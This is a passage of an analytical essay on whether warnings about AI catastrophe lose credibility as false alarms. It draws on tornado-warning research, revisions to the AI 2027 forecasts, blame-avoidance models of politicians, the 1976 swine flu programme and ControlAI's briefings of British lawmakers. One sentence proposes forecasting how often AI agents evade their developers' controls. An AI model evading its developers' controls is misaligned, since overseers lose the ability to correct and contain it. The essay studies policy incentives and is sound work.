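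If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to regain trust in those who had warned of it. A warning that prevents a disaster can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting how computers stored dates before the year 2000, and when little went wrong on New Year's Day, many people decided that the concern had been unwarranted. But AI warnings are rarely independent. If ten researchers raise the same alarm about the same model for the same reason, and it proves false, listeners should count one false alarm rather than ten.

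### Evidence from weather warnings

Weather forecasters have studied this problem for decades. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the strongest evidence that this does harm comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009). They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, raising an area's rate by one standard deviation increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

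That study measures casualties, not whether anyone ignored a warning. Surveys of what people did have given conflicting answers. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. A rate that people do not notice seems unlikely to change their behaviour, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

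Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. 58 percent said that a false alarm made them more likely to listen next time, and many reported relief and gratitude. But people may describe themselves too favorably in surveys. The study also had few places with reliable warnings for comparison, since the average false-alarm rate in these counties was about 87 percent, and for almost a third of respondents it was 100 percent.

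Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the false-alarm rate themselves. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students decide on 60 occasions whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer advised some students to salt once the chance of freezing reached 10 percent, and others only once it reached 20, 30 or 40 percent. False alarms made up 68 percent of its recommendations to salt at the lowest threshold and 53 percent at the highest.

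Students followed the advice most closely at the two middle settings. The most cautious setting produced the worst decisions, as the fable predicts, but the least cautious one did not improve decisions further, and students followed its advice less, perhaps because it missed too many freezing nights. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), reports that lowering the false-alarm rate slightly had no significant effect. In an earlier and less encouraging experiment in the dissertation, students who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

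Warning less often also has drawbacks. American forecasters have since raised their threshold for tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that this has led to fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in the change, even though the 2009 study found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount, so giving up lead time to avoid false alarms would not reduce casualties.

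These studies suggest that false alarms sometimes weaken the response to later warnings but seldom destroy it. Applying their numbers to AI would be a mistake. Heeding a tornado warning means spending a few minutes in a basement, and people know within the hour whether the warning was right. Heeding an AI warning can mean years of costly regulation, and the warning can remain unresolved for decades. People in the Southeast also know from experience that tornadoes are real, which may be why they forgive so many mistaken warnings, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Tornado warnings come from a single agency, while AI warnings come from many people who disagree, and the public may blame all of them for one person's error.

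### What people predicted about AI

The best-known warnings of 2023 contained no specific predictions of disaster, so they don't support the charge of crying wolf, which assumes that such predictions failed. The open letter asked for a six-month pause, and the statement on extinction gave no date. Geoffrey Hinton said that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Critics also cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2, an early language model, but the company was worried about misuse such as misinformation, not extinction.

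Some policy proposals have held up less well. In 2023 the Future Society, a policy non-profit, recommended outside audits for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, and a pause on any that developers could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that level. Asking for an audit is different from predicting a catastrophe without one, but people who see such models in everyday use may not care about the difference.

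A warning that gives no date cannot be proved wrong, so it is also hard to earn credit for issuing one. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, did give dates. It described how AI might automate coding and then AI research during 2027, leading quickly to superintelligence. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks.

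In January 2026 newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their dates. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo had written that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) replied that the reports contained substantial errors. Journalists had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The two can differ by years, because a forecaster may think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability after it. At the time of the scenario, Eli Lifland's median for its main coding milestone was already 2030. The reports had also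 attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. Lifland and his coauthors conceded that the old medians had not been displayed very prominently.

The dates soon moved again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because they had found that AI coding was improving faster than they expected. By the summer, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the coding milestone would arrive in mid-2027.

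Within months, it was clear that the January headlines had not proved the warning a false alarm. The scenario was too fast, but by much less than the headlines implied. It also made some clearly wrong predictions. It had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together and giving priority to acquiring chips by mid-2026, but its authors saw no sign of this. Its largest error was predicting that the public would pay more attention to AI. The survey chosen to measure AI's importance to the public showed no increase, which is some evidence against the view that visible progress will protect the credibility of people who warn.

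The 70 to 90 percent figure deserves some caution because the forecasters scored their own predictions. The figure depends on which measures they include and how they combine them, and they dropped some older predictions from the comparison. They have also decided to assume in their forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That is a sensible way to study the technology, but if a predicted event doesn't happen on time, they could blame regulation or some other delay.

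AI's critics have so far set some dates too early and chosen some thresholds badly, but they have not made a series of failed prophecies, though that could change. Even some people who defend them against the charge of raising false alarms accept that the charge would be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity had appeared by the mid-2030s.

### Whether overstatement did political damage

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the damage has already happened. He wants much more work on AI safety but says that people who called AGI imminent gave AI companies free publicity. They also made governments want the technology by presenting it as decisive for national survival. Marcus thinks this helps explain why the Trump administration turned on Anthropic when the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully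 autonomous drones. He also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

These complaints describe opposite reactions. Hype could harm the companies and the government only if people believed it, while the boy in the fable suffers because people don't believe him. Both reactions could happen in turn, but evidence that people believed hype does not show that they dismiss warnings. Marcus offers little evidence that the warnings caused the government's behaviour. Officials might have wanted the software anyway because it was useful, and the companies were advertising it themselves. Marcus also relies on the judgment that forecasts of rapid progress were wildly wrong, which looks much weaker after METR's findings at Anthropic.

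Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a narrower complaint in *Powerless Predictions*. He thinks forecasters have been broadly right about AI but advocates have failed to use their forecasts. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 advocates lost credibility by exaggerating how much harm existing models could do, without allowing for the companies' own incentives to prevent misuse. They also relied on limits on computing power that were becoming less precise, which Leicht says contributed to the veto of SB 1047. Governor Newsom's objection to selecting models by size supports that last point, but it shows only that a badly designed rule can lose support. Leicht does not measure how much credibility advocates lost by exaggerating.

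Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to stake its reputation on one narrow prediction, such as early job losses or early misuse, and to build its policies and alliances around it. An organisation that predicted correctly would be ready and credible when politicians suddenly needed advice. One that was wrong might become nearly obsolete, which Leicht accepts because others would have made different predictions. This works only if the public judges each organisation separately. If it treats them all as "the people who warn about AI", every failed prediction will somewhat reduce trust in the organisations that were right.

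### Stated probabilities and scored forecasts

A warner can try to limit the loss of credibility by stating a probability, and this approach has good experimental support. In LeClerc's road-salting task, students who received advice based on the correct 20 percent threshold made decisions with an average expected cost of $1,050. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice lowered this to $991, nearly halfway to the best possible result of $920. It also made students more likely to follow the advice, which lowering the false-alarm rate had not done.

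Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a larger effect. In one version of their game, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The chance of loss averaged 50 percent, so taking the risk was normally the better choice, but the chance was sometimes high enough to justify paying. When it was, students who saw the probability paid 88 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw only a recommendation. Past false alarms reduced compliance in both groups, but more among students who saw only recommendations. Explaining how the experimenters had worked out the recommendation did not work nearly as well as giving the probability.

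Probabilities can also reassure people too much. In another of LeClerc's experiments, salting was worthwhile at any chance of freezing above about 17 percent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. This is a serious problem for AI, where the case for acting often rests on a probability that sounds small. LeClerc got better results by giving both the probability and a recommendation. An AI researcher could likewise say that there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster and that a particular measure is worthwhile at anything above 2 percent. A false alarm would then be easier to forgive, because the researcher had said the disaster probably would not happen.

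But the students' probabilities came from tested weather models, and nobody has a comparable method for AI catastrophes. A precise figure could damage its author's credibility more than a vague one would if people later learn that it was a guess. Some campaigners also doubt that hedged language can produce urgent political action. The experiments did not test this, because their participants did not have to win a vote.

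Scoring forecasts is the other common remedy. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a review of its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. Scoring is of little use for forecasts of extinction because, as Narayanan and Kapoor showed, identifying a good forecaster of rare events would take an impractically large number of forecasts. It is more useful for forecasts of intermediate developments, such as how soon AI will be able to do a given task or how much its developers will earn.

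Correct predictions about those steps could restore trust quickly. In the earlier example, twenty quiet warnings reduced the listener's trust to 26 percent. If an accurate warner would get each intermediate prediction right 80 percent of the time and a worthless one 50 percent, three correct predictions in a row would raise that trust to about 59 percent. The calculation assumes that someone who forecasts AI's abilities well also understands its dangers, but a forecaster could be right about when AI will automate coding and still be wrong about whether the result will be a disaster. Listeners should therefore give more weight to scores on predictions close to the feared harm, such as how often AI agents evade their developers' controls, than to scores on predictions about benchmarks or revenue.

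## What early action costs the policymaker

A measure can be worthwhile for society but not worth the personal risk to the official who has to adopt it. Officials face a *career cost*, the harm to their own prospects from acting or failing to act, which may not match what society stands to lose.

Suppose a false alarm would cost an official 5, and blame for a missed disaster would cost 50. The disaster may be years away, and there is only a 30 percent chance that the official will still be in office to take the blame. The expected blame is therefore 0.3 × 50, or 15, and the official does better by acting when

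(1 − *p*) × 5 < *p* × 15

The official's action threshold is 25 percent. If the measure causes society a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 100, society's threshold is 1 percent. At any probability between 1 and 25 percent, society would gain from early action but the official would gain from waiting.

The official's threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Official's threshold |
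|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The official is certain to be in office when the disaster comes | 9% |
| People mistake a prevented disaster for a false alarm | 33% |
| A false alarm costs the official only 0.1 | 0.7% |

Short terms in office explain only part of the gap. Even an official who is certain to stay has a threshold for acting nine times society's, because blame for a disaster is only ten times as bad for a career as a false alarm, while the disaster is a hundred times as bad for society as the measure. In the last row, an official whose career barely suffers from false alarms will act too readily, because other people bear the consequences.

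### Crowds, voters and blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain why managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers receive useful information while the others receive noise, and employers judge both managers by their choices and the results. Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, since the same evidence misleads them. A manager who makes the same mistake as the other therefore looks more able than one who is wrong alone.

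Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers will usually copy each other even without that assumption. To apply their version to ministers, suppose two ministers start out 60 percent sure that a warning about AI is false. Each receives private advice, which is right 90 percent of the time for able ministers and 50 percent of the time for the rest. Half of all ministers are able, so on average the advice is right 70 percent of the time.

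The first minister receives reassuring advice and waits. The second minister receives alarming advice and, deciding alone, would have put the chance of danger at 61 percent and acted. But the second minister can infer the reassuring advice from the first minister's decision, and the two pieces of advice cancel out, leaving a 40 percent chance of danger. If observers assume that each choice reflects the minister's own advice, the second minister can expect them to put the chance that the second minister is able at 45 percent after waiting and 36 percent after acting, and so waits too.

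In this example, a minister who cares only about looking competent acts only if the danger is at least 50 percent likely to be real, however terrible the disaster would be, because observers reward ministers for being right and ignore the stakes. But the theory predicts conformity, which can lead to action as well as inaction. If both ministers had started out 60 percent sure that the danger was real, and the first had acted, the second could have copied that decision.

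Voters can create similar pressure. Snyder (2011) describes a 2001 paper in which Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts define *pandering* as adopting a policy that voters think is good for them when the politician knows another would be better. Their example is Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a difficult re-election in 1950, when fear of communism was at its height. He proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees seven months after denouncing one for University of California staff. His later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

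In a later model by Ashworth and Shotts, which Snyder also describes, voters re-elect a politician who does something popular unless events prove the choice wrong, but re-elect one who does something unpopular only if events prove it right. If voters are unlikely to find out which choice was right before the election, pandering is safer. Journalists usually help by telling voters who was right, but they make mistakes, and a politician may avoid a good but unpopular policy for fear that they will wrongly condemn it.

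Politicians will rarely be able to show before the next election that a law against an AI catastrophe in the 2030s was right, so they have a strong reason to avoid such a law if it is unpopular. If voters are demanding action on AI, though, politicians also have a reason to pass a popular law that does little good, since nobody will be able to prove before the election that it failed.

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. They therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, look for scapegoats, or switch sides once a position becomes popular. A politician who asks an expert panel to study AI for two years may want better evidence or may be shifting responsibility, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Weaver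 may overstate how much more voters react to losses than to gains, since later research on welfare reforms found that voters rewarded governments for expanding benefits about as much as they punished them for cuts.

### Votes for relief, but not for preparedness

The best-known evidence that voters discourage preparation comes from American disaster spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) combines federal spending records with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 counties. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training. It compares each county with itself over time and allows for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican, or a year in which the whole country turns against the president, should not distort the result.

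Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total. A president who moved money from relief to preparedness would have saved the country a great deal of money but lost votes.

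Healy and Malhotra suggest several explanations. Relief is paid to individuals, whereas everyone in the county shares a flood barrier. Relief also makes the news, while preparedness may bring benefits only after the president who funded it has left office. And people who receive a cheque know what they have gained, but nobody sees the damage a barrier prevented.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In two large national surveys, they found that most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. They kept these views after reading arguments for putting relief first. In real elections, ballot measures to fund disaster prevention were as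 likely to pass as other ballot measures.

The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents learn what a candidate has done to prevent disasters, and voters on a ballot measure decide on prevention directly, but in a presidential election few people know how much their county received for flood defences. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise their preventive work, so voters have little chance to reward it.

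This is encouraging for AI policy, because informing voters is easier than changing what they want. But the surveys covered only weather and disease, and voters who support flood barriers may not support AI evaluators.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 the American government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, a rare case in which officials acted early on a small chance of disaster and the disaster never came. That winter an unfamiliar flu virus infected several hundred soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. In an interview for WNYC Studios, the public health specialist Harvey Fineberg recalls that one soldier left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Scientists believed the virus was related to the one that caused the pandemic of 1918 and 1919.

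In March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo recommending vaccination for everyone. He described widespread swine flu the following winter as a strong possibility but gave no probability. He also made a version of the asymmetric-payoff argument, writing that the administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary death and illness. He presented the decision as urgent because manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine.

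President Gerald Ford was running for election that year. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) describes the choice as one between "shirking their public health duties" and giving Americans a treatment that might be unnecessary and harmful. Inaction was the greater risk to Ford's career. If he had rejected a written recommendation from the government's experts and a pandemic had followed within the year, voters would have known whom to blame. If a false alarm still counts as a loss of 5, and a pandemic after his refusal would certainly have brought blame counted as a loss of 500, the threshold for acting is only 1 percent. Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million.

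As a middle course, some experts wanted to make the vaccine but store it until swine flu appeared elsewhere. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu could spread faster than health workers could give the injections. This dispute was about lead time, a separate question from whether to produce the vaccine.

Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population. No pandemic came. In December the government suspended the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 400 cases. About 30 of the vaccinated people who developed the syndrome died.

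Ford lost the election, though few historians think swine flu was the reason. In his introduction to the official study of the programme, Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, recalls that less than two weeks after taking office in 1977, he had to decide whether to release the withheld flu vaccine. He had Sencer replaced that same month. New administrations often choose their own agency heads, so the false alarm may not have been the only cause, but Sencer had run the CDC for more than a decade.

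The decision to prepare looks better than its reputation. The 1968 flu pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans. If vaccination would have prevented 10,000 deaths in a similar pandemic, a tenth of that toll, accepting 30 deaths from the vaccine would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.3 percent. Storing the vaccine instead would have avoided those 30 deaths, at the risk of a slower response.

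In *The Swine Flu Affair*, the study that Califano commissioned, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticise officials for deciding more than they had to in the spring and for failing to plan how they would reconsider. By the autumn, months had passed without an outbreak, but nobody had agreed in advance how that should affect the programme. In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg treat it as obvious that Ford should not have been the programme's public face. A president who has personally promised vaccinations for everyone finds it harder to scale the programme back.

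The 1976 swine flu alarm proved false within a year, much sooner than most warnings about AI could. The vaccine also harmed people, so critics of David Sencer, the CDC director who had recommended mass vaccination, could point to identifiable victims. An official who hired AI evaluators too early would mostly face complaints about waste.

### Briefing lawmakers on extinction

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of how politicians react when asked to take a public position on AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, covers 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. The group asked lawmakers to support a statement that refers to the 2023 warning about extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful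 systems.

When ControlAI first showed people the statement, MPs and their staff said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Yet more than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026. Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, reports that about half of the British lawmakers the group briefs go on to support the campaign, up from about a third in the first months.

The first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less effort. The theory of reputation would predict this. If having cosigners reduces the penalty for looking foolish from 5 to 1, the official's threshold in the first example falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. An observer therefore learns less about the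 danger from the hundredth signature than from the first.

Lawmakers held back partly because they feared for their careers, but also because many had never heard of the risks from superintelligence and had only a few staff to cover every subject. One stopped a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

lgonza and a co-author, who compared the campaign with eight others in Britain, give later figures. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, and about 48.5 percent of those who had not already supported the campaign did so after a meeting. The group had held just over 160 meetings, so perhaps 45 of the signatories joined without being won over at one.

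The breakdown of signatories is a rough test of how much elections matter, because members of the House of Lords never face voters. They made up 35 percent of those briefed by February and about 37 percent of those who had signed by May, an estimate based on the 93 Westminster signatories being split almost equally between the two chambers. Members of the Lords were therefore hardly more willing to sign than everyone else. This suggests that fear of losing an election was a small obstacle, though lawmakers may have worried more about what colleagues and party leaders would think.

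All of these figures come from people who want the campaign to succeed. ControlAI counts its own results, and lgonza belongs to a community founded by some of ControlAI's staff, a conflict of interest disclosed in the comparison. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. Nobody independent has interviewed the lawmakers who declined to sign, so the accounts of their reasons come from the campaigners who failed to persuade them.

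Signing a statement is also a small commitment. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, compared with about 46 who had signed the statement. The gap shows that a signature is weak evidence of support for a measure with serious drawbacks, though it doesn't prove that the other signatories opposed the amendment, since few MPs sponsor any given one. Most of the signatories are backbenchers, who would not have to carry out the policy or answer for its failure. ControlAI had secured only about one meeting with a minister, while government records show at least 530 between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters.

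### What changed in the 2026 midterms

American politicians had reason to fear that acting early would put their seats at risk. García Martínez reports that before the midterm elections of November 2026, Silicon Valley companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million through two campaign groups to unseat politicians they considered insufficiently supportive of AI development. Such a threat can work without being carried out, because a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming a target.

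The election results weakened the threat from the industry's campaign groups. The AI policy publication Transformer judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that these groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. It considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature. However, Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and when the swing is that large, a group's record depends partly on which party's candidates it backed.

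It is less clear that voters will now punish politicians for doing nothing. Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. A politician could satisfy voters on all three issues without preparing for transformative AI.

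The midterms therefore seem to have reduced the career penalty for acting more than they increased the penalty for inaction. In the first example, halving the penalty for a false alarm would lower the official's threshold from 25 to about 14 percent, still far above society's. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These could change the incentives more, because a politician who has heard a specific warning on the record will find it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

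### Bringing the thresholds closer

A false alarm hurts each politician less when the parties act together, since opponents who voted for a measure cannot easily attack it. The briefings in Britain suggest that parties could act together on AI, because García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than party. But if every party ignores a warning, none can accuse the others of negligence. Suppose this reduces the blame for a missed disaster from 50 to 10. The official's threshold for acting then rises from 25 to about 63 percent.

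Politicians can agree on a policy without having been honest with one another. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* extends the theory of pandering to legislatures, where several politicians share private evidence before choosing a policy. Under some conditions, they misrepresent their evidence to persuade colleagues to adopt the popular policy.

An independent body can employ people who expect to be in their jobs when the consequences arrive. Raising the chance of still being in office from 30 to 90 percent lowers the threshold in the first example to 10 percent. But such a body may become too cautious. If its staff would be blamed for a catastrophe but face a penalty of only 0.1 for a false alarm, their threshold falls to about 0.2 percent, below society's 1 percent, and they will demand precautions that do more harm than good. An AI regulator would therefore need to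 be accountable for delaying useful products as well as for missing dangers. Independence also does not prevent badly framed choices, since the 1976 programme began with a recommendation from career health officials.

When officials decide, they could also record the probability they relied on, the expected cost, the case against the measure and the evidence that would change their minds. Critics could then judge officials by what they knew at the time. A false alarm would be easier to forgive, as it is for researchers who state probabilities. An official who had ignored a worrying estimate would have a poor defence if the disaster happened.

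After the swine flu programme, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, similarly recommended that when officials have to make decisions based on very limited scientific data, they should set points at which they will formally reassess the programme. Sencer's memo shows why a one-sided record is not enough. It put great pressure on Ford to act but included no probability or review date, so nobody had a basis for stopping.

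The simplest remedy, which follows from Gilens and colleagues' findings, is for officials who prepare to tell voters what they are doing, and for pollsters to tell officials how much the public supports prevention. Neither step requires a new institution, but politicians who publicise their preparations also draw more attention to a false alarm.

The 5 that an official stands to lose is a private career loss and does not belong in society's calculation. Counting it as part of *C* would let officials block any measure by pointing to the harm to themselves. Officials who wait can defend the decision by showing that the danger is improbable, that the measure would be expensive or ineffective, or that they would learn something useful by waiting. Fear of embarrassment does not justify waiting, even when it explains the decision. But advocates cannot assume that every refusal comes from fear.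 Some officials have good reasons, and a measure may be unpopular because voters have noticed a real drawback that its supporters missed.
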